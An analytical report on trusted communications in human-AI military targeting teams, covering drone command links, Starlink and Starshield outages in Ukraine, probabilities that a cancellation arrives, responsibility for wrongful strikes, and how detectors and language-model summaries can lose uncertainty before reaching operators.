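# Trusted communications in human-AI military teams and responsibility for targeting decisions

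## Who exchanges what in a human-AI targeting team

A human-AI team is a group of people and AI components that divide the work of one military task and depend on each other's messages. In targeting, the task is to find a possible target, judge whether it is lawful and worth attacking, and then attack it or leave it alone. Software does a growing part of this work. It searches video for vehicles, ranks possible targets for a staff officer and, in some weapons, steers the last stretch of the flight. Every handover between a person and the software is a message, and a late or wrong message can lead the team to kill the wrong people. Working out afterwards who was to blame requires knowing what information each person had when they acted.

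Armed forces have practical reasons for working this way. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) points to the rate of losses in current wars. Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and armies under that pressure want large numbers of cheap machines. They also want machines that keep working where the enemy cuts communication. Poor communication is therefore a reason to give a weapon autonomy, but it also stops an operator from correcting the weapon.

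The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" misleads designers and users, who would do better to think of AI as a powerful tool under human control. The US National Academies' study *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* keeps the word because the members depend on each other, but rejects any inference that people and AI then have equal authority or responsibility. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers into five kinds of team and questions whether findings about one kind apply to another. For example, a study of a person and an AI system playing a video game may show little about a drone crew.

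### One attack, message by message

In an invented example, a strike drone with onboard target recognition is flying along a road behind the front. Its sensor is a camera, and its AI component is the software that turns the pictures into statements such as "truck, moving north". A distant operator watches the pictures and sends commands. A commander has decided what the drone may attack, in which area and until what hour. Signallers, satellite companies and software engineers, none of whom sees the road, maintain the link (the radio, satellite or cable connection between operator and machine).

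The drone approaches a vehicle, and these messages follow:

| Message | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensor and AI component to operator | There is a vehicle on the road, at this position |
| Recommendation | AI component to operator, who passes it to the commander | Probably a military truck; suggested as the next target |
| Approval | Commander to operator | You may attack this vehicle |
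| Order | Operator to weapon | Attack it |
| Status report | Weapon to operator | Order received; current position, picture and time to impact |
| Cancellation | Operator to weapon | Break off the attack |

Problems begin with the exchange in the last row. As the drone closes in, the picture sharpens and the operator notices what may be a red cross on the vehicle's roof, though it could be a stain or a strip of tape. The vehicle may be an ambulance, which the law of war protects, and the operator has a few seconds to send the cancellation.

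Soldiers call this whole process a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a kill chain. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, lists functions within it that a machine can take over: tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to a human operator, prioritizing selected targets, choosing when to fire, and guiding the weapon in its final approach (CNAS, 2021). Weapons differ in which of these functions they automate, so the messages a person sees also differ. A commander may also approve a class of vehicles in advance, in which case nobody separately approves this vehicle.

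The machine sends sensor information or a forecast of a detonation's effects, and the human sends back commands to select, track or engage. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) argue in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* that this exchange makes it hard to tell which member of the team made a given decision. For example, an operator may approve a target that the software has already identified as a truck.

Who can communicate with whom also matters. Hughes and Habli distinguish teams where all communication passes through one central member, teams where it moves up and down a hierarchy, and teams where everyone can reach everyone. The drone case combines the first two. The commander knows about the vehicle only what the operator passes on, and the operator knows only what the camera and software supply. Neither has a second view of the road unless someone has arranged one. The people who maintain the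 network also send messages, such as a warning that the satellite connection will be down for ten minutes. An operator who doesn't get that warning may assume the drone is sending nothing because it has found nothing.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further human action. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a human decision-maker. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that decision-support software may gather and present data, predict what is likely to happen, or advise a course of action. This software does not fire weapons and influences an attack only through what it shows the decision-maker.

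Writers describe the human's role by its position in a decision "loop", and Bode sets out the usual terms. A person *in the loop* must authorise the release of force. This amounts to an approval rule, under which no attack happens unless a human message permits it. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon can detect a target and fire while the operator supervises, perhaps with little time to object. This is a veto rule, under which the attack goes ahead unless a human message stops it. With the person *out of the loop* (Bode writes "off"), the weapon finds, tracks and attacks with no human involvement or oversight. If the drone's operator hesitates over the possible red cross and has so far sent nothing, the attack on the vehicle goes ahead under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

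Bode and the Pentagon define "autonomous weapon system" differently. Bode reserves the term for weapons with nobody in or on the loop. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on such weapons, applies the term to any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a drone with a human on the loop is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not under Bode's. The Pentagon's wider definition is more useful here because it depends on what the weapon can do when it receives no message.

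US policy also has a "semi-autonomous" class, for weapons that engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, roughly equates this class with having a human in the loop and shows that a weapon's hardware does little to determine the operator's role. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Earlier versions of another drone, the Switchblade 600, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, although operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only at the final dive. The kind of human involvement can therefore change during a single flight.

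Bode also warns against taking comfort in the phrase "human in the loop". A person who only confirms the last step may be there for show, and attention to that step distracts from earlier ones such as data preparation. The objection is sound, but the last step still matters. In the ambulance case, the operator's cancellation is the only remaining chance to correct an error from an earlier stage.

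The American position is shifting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine was describing possible future systems. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so the 2023 definitions may no longer be current. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense to ask what would protect service members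 if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' judgement over the use of force.

### What makes a channel trustworthy

"Trusted communications" is ambiguous because it can refer to a person's trust in the communications or to the communications' trustworthiness, and either can exist without the other. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines trust in a human-machine team as a person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its assigned tasks. It quotes an earlier Center for Naval Analyses study, which says that trust "is not an innate trait of the system". Engineers can make a link resistant to interference, but that does not guarantee that the person using it will trust it appropriately. A tired operator may believe everything on the screen, while one who has seen two false alarms may ignore a correct warning.

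The aim is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Konaev and colleagues point out that people with too little trust leave good equipment unused, while people with too much rely on equipment that is not reliable enough. They also found that US defence research had focused on features of the machine, such as transparency and robustness, and had studied trust itself much less.

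For the channel there are four tests, which apply to each message in the table:

1. The message arrives in time for the receiver to act on it. This depends on availability (the share of the time in which a message can get through when it is needed) and latency (the delay between sending and arrival).
2. It comes from the sender it names. Proof of this is authentication.
3. Nobody and nothing has altered it on the way. Assurance of this is integrity.
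4. The receiver understands it as the sender meant it.

Communications engineers have long worked on the first three. The fourth is studied more in research on teams, and it applies to machines as well as people. If the operator presses "abort" to spare one vehicle and the software interprets the command as "drop this target and move to the next one in the queue", the communication has failed even though the message arrived promptly and intact.

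All four affect whether the operator controls anything. The National Academies study reports five conditions that Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group, set for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. A good channel helps with most of these, but it can't give freedom of choice to an operator whose standing orders rule out refusing a recommendation. The Pentagon recognised the danger of bad channels as early as 2012, when the first version of its Directive 3000.09 listed "communications degradation" and failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks, alongside coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

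Enemy jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, is the obvious threat to the first test. But a link that is free of jamming, encrypted and properly authenticated can still deliver a falsehood. Cryptography protects a message between the time the sender's equipment signs it and the time the receiver's equipment checks it, so it can't correct an error made before signing. Suppose the drone's engineers trained its software on thousands of pictures of military trucks and hardly any of ambulances, and the software labels an ambulance "military truck". The label reaches the operator at once, from the right drone, unaltered, and the operator reads it as the designers intended, so it passes all four tests despite being wrong. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, warns in a chapter on moral responsibility for civilian harm that if engineers spend their time categorising military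 targets and little of it on protected objects, the resulting system will not give priority to seeing or protecting civilians.

Walker-Munro and Assaad describe a hypothetical attack in which sensor drones assess a convoy as a legitimate military target and the pilot of an attack aircraft strikes it. An investigation then shows that the vehicles held fleeing refugees and that the drones had misinterpreted their sensor data. This can happen even when the communications link works properly. An enemy who has taken over a drone's computer can also cause it deliberately, because the false reports will carry the drone's genuine signature.

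A message that was true when sent can also be misleading by the time someone uses it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The approval is genuine, but the formation it describes no longer exists. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area, and whether the commander is liable if they hit something else. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, adds to these problems.

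### Responsible in which sense

Suppose the cancellation comes too late and the ambulance burns. The question "Who was responsible?" then has several answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. Devitt takes a list of these meanings from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, a 2023 statement that the philosopher Shannon Vallor published.

*Causal responsibility* concerns what made an event happen. Here, the causes include the operator's order, the missing ambulance pictures and the delay on the link. *Moral responsibility* concerns who must answer for the deaths, and *legal responsibility* concerns who is legally liable for them. *Role responsibility* concerns whose duty it was to do each task. The operator had to watch the picture, the commander had to set limits, and the signaller had to report a failing link. The Declaration adds *virtue responsibility*,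 which is how trustworthy a person or organisation is. A supplier that hid poor test results would be less trustworthy whether or not its software caused this strike.

A person can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. The operator plainly helped to cause the deaths but may have done everything the role required. The signaller may have neglected a duty without being liable for the deaths. The Declaration also treats responsibility as a relation, so it matters to whom a person is responsible as well as for what. An operator has different responsibilities to the commander and to the people in the ambulance.

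In Devitt's account of moral blame, people are blameworthy only if they knew the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. This excuses operators whom others informed badly, partly or not at all, unless the operators did something that kept them from being properly informed, such as switching off a warning because it was annoying. Devitt nonetheless predicts that after an incident society will punish the operators, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. The prediction is part of an argument about design and isn't based on a count of cases. Some philosophers instead fear a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it.

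The central question is what a person is responsible for when they base a decision on what a channel delivers and the channel fails. The drone operator's responsibility depends partly on whether the false label came with any sign of doubt, whether the cancellation left the control station before the drone hit, and whether the operator knew that morning that the link had been dropping out. The commander who sent the drone up over that link must also answer whether they knew about the dropouts.

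## How the link between operator and weapon works and fails

When a drone operator decides that the mark on a vehicle's roof is probably a red cross and presses "abort", equipment at the two ends of the link has to encode, encrypt, authenticate, transmit and acknowledge the command before it can take effect. Each step protects against one kind of threat but not others. Which step failed affects who is to blame, because different people could have prevented different failures.

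### From keypress to weapon

Encoding turns the keypress into a string of bits that identifies the command, the drone and the target. The string normally includes a serial number or the time of sending. The encoder also adds extra bits that it calculates from the others, and the receiver uses these to find and often repair bits that noise has flipped. The extra bits protect only against accidental errors, since anyone who knows the format can read or write such a message.

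Encryption scrambles the bits with a secret key, so an enemy who picks up the signal can't read it. The enemy can still detect the transmission and may work out where the operator is. Encryption doesn't reliably prevent tampering either. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the scrambled message flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker can alter a message without being able to read it.

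Authentication lets the drone detect forged or altered messages. The control station uses a key to calculate a short tag from each message and sends the two together. The drone checks the tag and rejects the message if they don't match. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag for a new or altered message. But a valid tag proves only that the sending equipment held the key, so someone who captures a control station can use it to send commands with valid tags.

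Russian forces exploited a similar weakness in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. According to The Insider's *No connection* (2026), they obtained terminals through import schemes and activated the accounts in the names of front people in third countries. The terminals were genuine, but their users were not the registered customers. On 27 January 2026 a Russian drone, reportedly steered through Starlink, hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region and killed six people, one of them a serviceman. Within days Ukraine blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, and on 2 February its defence minister announced a whitelist under which only registered terminals would keep working. Registration ties a terminal to a person or unit that the authorities have checked, but it doesn't help if the enemy captures a registered terminal.

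Engineers can make the signal between operator and weapon harder to jam by using more power, a narrower beam or rapid changes of frequency, but none of these guarantees that it gets through. Cryptography protects the integrity of commands, making a forged one almost useless to the forger, but it does nothing for availability, which is whether genuine commands arrive.

Finally, the drone sends back an acknowledgement so the operator knows it received the command. The acknowledgement can get lost too, so an operator who hears nothing can't tell whether the drone missed the command or its reply was lost. If the operator confirms the acknowledgement, the same uncertainty applies to whether the confirmation arrived. An acknowledgement of receipt also doesn't prove that the drone has turned away.

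### What can go wrong on the way

Jamming attacks the link's availability and can affect its two directions differently, because a jammer near the drone mainly disturbs what the drone receives. The operator may then see an ambulance clearly but be unable to call off the attack.

In spoofing, the enemy sends a false signal that passes for a genuine one. Authentication blocks this on the command link as long as the keys stay secret. Drones also depend on other signals, such as satellite navigation, many of which are unauthenticated. A drone that receives false navigation signals may report a wrong position in a correctly authenticated message.

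In a replay attack, the enemy records a genuine message, such as an order to attack, and transmits it again later. The tag is still valid because nobody has changed the message. The encoder therefore includes a serial number and the time, and the receiver usually rejects any message that is too old or whose serial number it has already accepted.

Congestion occurs when users send more data than the link can carry, so messages are delayed or lost. The US Navy had this problem while testing groups of unmanned boats. Wilkins's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* quotes the Navy: "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load." Adding drones to a swarm can therefore weaken the operator's control over each of them.

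Equipment also fails without enemy involvement. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to internal Navy documents reported by Reuters (2026). Failures can also be partial. For example, the Link 16 data network and the friend-or-foe system aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg had faults before the ship shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024.

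Several of these failures look the same to the operator, who sees the picture freeze or gets no response from the drone. The operator may be unable to tell whether the link will recover in two seconds or two hours, and so may not know whether to keep trying or warn someone.

### Radio, satellite and fibre-optic cable

The type of link largely determines which failures are likely.

| Link | Range | Exposure to jamming | Dependence on a supplier |
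|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Short; hills and the horizon get in the way | High, especially near the front | Low during a flight, since the unit holds both ends |
| Satellite | Hundreds of kilometres | Lower, but not zero | High; whoever runs the network can slow it or cut it off |
| Fibre-optic cable | The length of cable the drone can carry | None on the cable itself, which carries light | Needed to obtain the cable, but no supplier can switch it off in flight |

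Ukraine uses radio, fibre-optic and satellite links. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report from late November 2026, describes most short-range drones near the front as controlled by radio and some by fibre-optic cable. A cable can snag or break, and jamming can still affect a drone's satellite navigation. For attacks on Russian supply lines farther back, Ukraine depends heavily on Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink. Satellite control gives drones the range for these attacks and, according to The Insider, makes them resistant to electronic warfare. Before the whitelist, Russian drones using Starlink were hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front.

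Satellite links make operators dependent on whoever runs the satellites. Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) showed how much could depend on one person's order. In the same coverage, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, explained that operators of sea drones use the satellite antennas to steer and to view the video from which they classify targets. An operator who loses such a link can therefore lose both the ability to stop an attack and the evidence that would have prompted them to stop it.

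Ukrainian units have looked for substitutes, and Mint lists their drawbacks. Mesh networks, in which drones relay radio signals to one another, need expensive equipment, and the video often lags badly. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. The European provider OneWeb has far fewer satellites than Starlink and more expensive terminals. HiSKY, an Israeli service, works even inside Russia, where Starlink and Starshield don't, but requires specialists to be present during missions. Switching is also slow because many drones have to go back to the manufacturer before they can use another system.

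### Starlink and Starshield outages in Ukraine

On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed across the whole Ukrainian front as part of a global outage. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that the outage lasted about two and a half hours and that a SpaceX vice-president attributed it to a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that units had carried out combat missions without a video feed and had used strike drones for reconnaissance. He did not specify whether the pilots themselves lost the picture or only the headquarters that watch their video. For many short-range drones, it is plausible that only the headquarters lost it, since the pilots fly them by radio rather than through Starlink.

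If headquarters lost the video while pilots kept theirs, a commander could no longer check what a pilot was about to hit. Hunder (2025), in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a system that combines video from thousands of drone crews. Dmitriev called relying on cloud services to command units and relay reconnaissance a "huge risk", and wanted local systems that work without the internet.

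This kind of failure barely shows in an average. A service that fails for two and a half hours in a year and otherwise works perfectly is available 99.97% of the time, but an operator cannot use it to cancel an attack during those hours.

A different problem arose on the night of 14 October 2026, when Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above about 160 km/h. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that the armed forces had received no warning and that the limit had disrupted a number of missions. The limit was also unpredictable. A defence ministry source in UA.News' *Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine reason for Starlink disruption* (2026) said disconnections had been recorded at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h,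 depending on the unit and the equipment.

Accounts differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said it lasted only one day, but that some missions failed and his side lost drones when communications cut out, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces*. The defence ministry reported normal speeds, above 400 km/h, only on 24 October, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Service may have returned to some units earlier than to others.

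A second period of restrictions began around 10 November. By 27 November, Myronyshena (2026) was reporting in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, citing two military sources, that the cap still applied over occupied Ukraine, where it had caused heavy drone losses and forced the military to cancel missions. Slower drones are easier to shoot down, so pilots need more of them for each target. The limits were also erratic. "We don't really know what to expect," a pilot with the call sign Loza told the Journal's reporters. Pilots said they could sometimes reach 125 miles an hour (about 200 km/h), while at other times the connection failed at low speed.

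A weak link can harm civilians even when nobody attacks them by mistake. Ukraine also steers interceptor drones through Starshield, and at 160 km/h they have little chance of catching Russia's jet-powered attack drones. President Zelensky said in a statement on 12 November that some Russian strikes had already got through for this reason, according to BNT's *Зеленски съобщи за системни ограничения на "Старшийлд* (2026).

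Sources disagree about who imposed the limits. The Journal reports that Musk ordered the October cap. Musk denied responsibility, and AP quotes him as saying that the US government owns and controls Starshield; the Pentagon did not answer AP's questions. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that, according to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restriction in November and blamed "some kind of technical issue". Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian soldiers and officials, who wanted the limits lifted, and none of them says how many drones were lost. Still, several units independently described the same cut-off speed, so the cap itself is hard to doubt.

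These reports show that a pilot can lose control of a drone because of a decision that neither the pilot nor the enemy made, though none describes a civilian who died because a cancellation failed to arrive. Because the cap affects only fast-moving terminals, a working connection at headquarters doesn't show that the drone's connection will work. A commander planning a mission on 13 October had no reason to expect such a loss of control, but one planning in late November did.

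### The odds that a cancellation arrives

In the invented example, suppose that the drone will hit the vehicle in 20 seconds. The operator needs 8 seconds to decide, which leaves 12. The control station sends the cancellation at once and repeats it every 2 seconds, so it makes 6 attempts before impact. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting through, and the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

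1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984.

Now add a 30% chance that an enemy jams the link for the whole period. During jamming no attempt gets through, so the cancellation arrives only if there is no jamming and at least one of the six attempts succeeds:

0.7 × 0.984 = 0.69.

The risk of jamming raises the probability of failure from under 2% to about 31%. Repetition works well against random loss because each attempt is a fresh chance, but it doesn't help against jamming, where a single cause defeats every attempt. If the control station sent the message every second and made 12 attempts, the probability of success without jamming would rise to 0.9998. With the risk of jamming, it would rise only from 0.69 to 0.70, and more repetitions couldn't take it any higher.

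A second link would help more if it didn't share the first link's weaknesses. If two links fail independently and each delivers the cancellation 69% of the time, both fail in about 10% of cases. But backups often share more components than they appear to. AP notes that Starshield can draw on the wider Starlink satellite network, so a unit with both kinds of terminal may have no backup against a fault in the part they share.

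Latency leaves time for fewer attempts. If the picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 2 seconds to reach the drone, only 4 attempts can arrive before impact, and the chance of success without jamming falls to 0.94. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats the time between a system's failure and a human correction as a key part of the risk because it determines how much damage the system can do. Even when a person is supervising, he writes, correction is delayed because communications take time and so does understanding that something is wrong. In the example, the operator takes 8 seconds and the link takes 4, so a faster link alone would remove less than half of the delay.

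By the same arithmetic, the operator may not know afterwards whether the cancellation arrived. Suppose that the drone answers every copy it receives and that each answer also has a 50% chance of getting back. Ignoring delays, each attempt then produces a confirmation 25% of the time. Without jamming, the drone receives the cancellation in 98% of cases, but the operator sees at least one confirmation in only about 82%. If no confirmation comes and jamming is possible, there is still about a 27% chance that the drone received the command, so an operator who reports not knowing whether it did may be telling the truth.

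All these probabilities are invented, and assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently is optimistic, because real losses tend to come in clusters. "Things seem fine, and then suddenly you're dealing with connection problems," Loza said of Starshield. An attempt made two seconds after a failed one is probably more likely than average to fail too.

Under a veto rule, the 0.69 is the chance that the operator can save the ambulance. Under an approval rule with the same link, it would be the chance that permission to attack arrives, and jamming would protect everything on the road, including the enemy's trucks. A drone's behavior after it loses contact depends on how its makers programmed it. A commander who launches under a veto rule knowing that jamming is likely has accepted in advance that late corrections may fail.

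### How old the picture is

Even when messages arrive, the operator may be looking at the past. Age of information measures this. At any moment it is the present time minus the time at which the newest update received so far was generated:

age = present time − time when the newest received update was generated.

The age of information differs from latency, which is the delay of a single message. Suppose that the drone sends a still picture every 10 seconds and each one takes 2 seconds to arrive. The latency is always 2 seconds, but the operator's latest picture is 2 seconds old when it arrives and 12 seconds old just before the next one replaces it. If one picture goes missing, the age reaches 22 seconds. An engineer could therefore truthfully report a latency of 2 seconds while the operator was working from a picture that was 20 seconds old.

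A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 300 metres in 20 seconds. If the operator then takes 8 seconds to decide and no newer picture arrives, the vehicle may have moved 420 metres. On a busy road, another vehicle may now be at the original position. An order to attack "the truck at this position" would then send the drone after the wrong vehicle.

A picture's age is measured from when the camera took it, so resending an old picture doesn't make it current. A connection that works but is slow doesn't keep the operator's picture current either. Olena Tregub, who heads a Ukrainian anti-corruption commission, told AP in discussing Starshield that drone operators need clear video in real time, so being able to connect is not enough. Video needs far more capacity than a one-word command, so a weakened link may still carry "abort" when it can no longer carry the picture that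 would show the operator why to send it.

### Whether the network itself deserves trust

Armies are now using shared software to connect many links between operators and weapons, so anyone who uses one link has to trust the whole network. The US Army's version is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. Anduril won $100 million to build a prototype with partners including Microsoft and the data company Palantir.

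On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, signed a blunt memo about that prototype. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, in the trade publication Breaking Defense, was the first report of the memo. In *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), which followed, Stone reported for Reuters that Chiulli had complained that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

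Each complaint concerns a different threat to the exchange between operator and weapon. If the Army can't control access, people with no role in an attack may be able to read the target data. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because it confirms who users are but doesn't limit what they can see. If nobody can track what users do, an investigator may be unable to find out who approved a target. A tamper-evident log helps only if the approval was recorded in it. If the software is unverified, hostile code could change a target's position before the system attaches a valid tag.

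Chiulli also warned of the "likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access" to the platform, according to Reuters, and wanted the Army to treat the system as very high risk. It is hard to argue that an operator should have noticed an undetectable intrusion. That excuse is weaker for senior officials, because the memo put the risk in writing.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the Army had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the report "an outdated snapshot", and a Palantir spokesperson said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". These replies contradict the memo less than they seem to. Chiulli was describing an early prototype, so later repairs are compatible with what he wrote. His warning also covered third-party applications running on the platform,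 which Palantir's statement didn't address.

The programme has grown since then. In December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of its funding until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). In March 2026 the Army nevertheless awarded Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose the company's Lattice software to combine the data, applications and AI models in NGC2, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The U.S. Army's August release *Army leaders* described NGC2 as "ready to scale" after exercises with two infantry divisions.

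Army officials also described new security checks that month in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and cybersecurity teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences alongside the field tests. If done thoroughly, these checks would answer much of the complaint about unverified software. But code scans can't show whether the Army now controls who sees what, or could reconstruct which user approved a particular target.

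## What the operator is shown and how far it can be believed

In the hypothetical example, the operator has little information about the vehicle except the words "probably a military truck" on the screen until the drone gets close. The software produces this label through a series of calculations, and at each stage it discards information that might have given the operator reason to doubt the label.

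### From camera to recommendation

A camera records light as a grid of numbers. A detector, a program trained on thousands of labelled pictures, searches the grid for patterns that resemble its examples. For each object it finds, it calculates a score for every class its designers chose. A common method scales these scores so that they add up to 1, and the screen shows the class with the highest score. If a vehicle scores 0.52 for "military truck", 0.43 for "ambulance" and 0.05 for "bus", the screen shows "military truck", just as it would if the score for "military truck" were 0.99.

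The scores are also less reliable as probabilities than they look. A detector with no "ambulance" class has to divide a total score of 1 among the classes it has, so it may give an ambulance 0.95 for "military truck". Engineers call scores calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that about 80% of the vehicles scoring 0.8 for "truck" are trucks. Scores that are calibrated on the detector's test pictures may not be calibrated in fog or in another country.

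Other software then follows the vehicle, combines the label with stored intelligence and ranks the result.

| Step | What comes out | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to picture | An image of the road | The lens is dirty, or one of two cameras has failed |
| Picture to label | "Military truck" | The 0.43 for "ambulance" |
| Label to track | One vehicle, followed over time | A gap in which two vehicles may have changed places |
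| Track to combined record | "Military truck at a supply depot" | Who identified the depot, and when |
| Record to ranked list | "Target 4 of 30" | Why it ranks fourth, and the option of waiting |

A single screen can show information of widely different ages. The picture of the road may be two seconds old and the entry for the depot ten years old, yet both appear on the same map in the same colours. Combining sources can also create false agreement. If two databases copied "supply depot" from the same old report, the software may count that report as two confirmations.

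Nobody could work with a screen that showed everything, so designers have to leave things out. An omission matters if it could change the decision. Leaving out a score of 0.43 for a protected vehicle could change it, but leaving out a score of 0.05 for a bus probably couldn't.

### Summaries by language models

Some of the analysis behind targets now involves language models, which produce fluent text by predicting which words come next. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. Maven, Palantir's platform, combines satellite images with other intelligence, and US commanders use it to plan attacks.

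Uncertainty is easily lost in prose. A detector's output has a field for the confidence score, and an empty field is noticeable. But a sentence such as "a truck has stopped at the depot" reads as complete without a score, so the operator can't tell from it whether the score was 0.52 or 0.99. A language model can also hallucinate, or produce a statement that no source supports.

The risk grows when several AI agents work in a chain, each using the previous one's output. In an invented example, a vision program outputs "possible truck, 0.52". A second program shortens this to "truck near the depot". A third, which infers what vehicles are doing, writes "truck supplying the depot", and a fourth ranks the vehicle highly for that reason. No camera recorded a delivery, but the ranking program could not distinguish the guess from an observation. Even fairly reliable programs can lose a caveat this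 way. If four programs each pass it on 90% of the time, it reaches the operator in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

Three Democratic senators have asked for an investigation of a suspected case in which US Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence containing an AI-generated falsehood, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The military reportedly aborted an interdiction operation that the intelligence had prompted. The senators were relying on a press report and released nothing that establishes what happened. Hehir (2026), who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, warns in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a partly hallucinated assessment could feed a target recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

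Readers are not good at spotting weak answers in fluent text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. They judged more accurately when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence.

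Designers can reduce the problem by keeping the score, source and time in separate fields alongside the text, and by linking each sentence to the picture or report it is based on. An operator who opens the link for "supplying the depot" and finds nothing there knows that the claim is a guess. But an operator with 20 seconds doesn't have time to do this.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector with known error rates doesn't by itself tell the operator how likely a flagged vehicle is to be hostile. That also depends on how common hostile vehicles are. Take an invented detector that flags 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of all others, on a road where 2% of vehicles are hostile. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 200 are hostile, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 others. The probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is therefore

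(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%.

Nearly three out of four flags are wrong. An operator who has heard only that the detector "finds 90%" may think a flag is 90% likely to be correct. The supplier could also truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since the detector classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on this road.

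If half the vehicles were hostile, a flag from the same detector would be right about 95% of the time. The operator therefore needs a local figure, such as "about 27 of every 100 vehicles flagged on this road are hostile". To calculate this, the software needs the detector's two error rates in present conditions and an estimate of the share of hostile vehicles. That estimate is probably the least reliable of these numbers. If the true share is 1%, the 27% falls to 15%, and if it is 5%, it rises to 49%. A display that reflected this uncertainty would show that range, along with who made the estimate and when.

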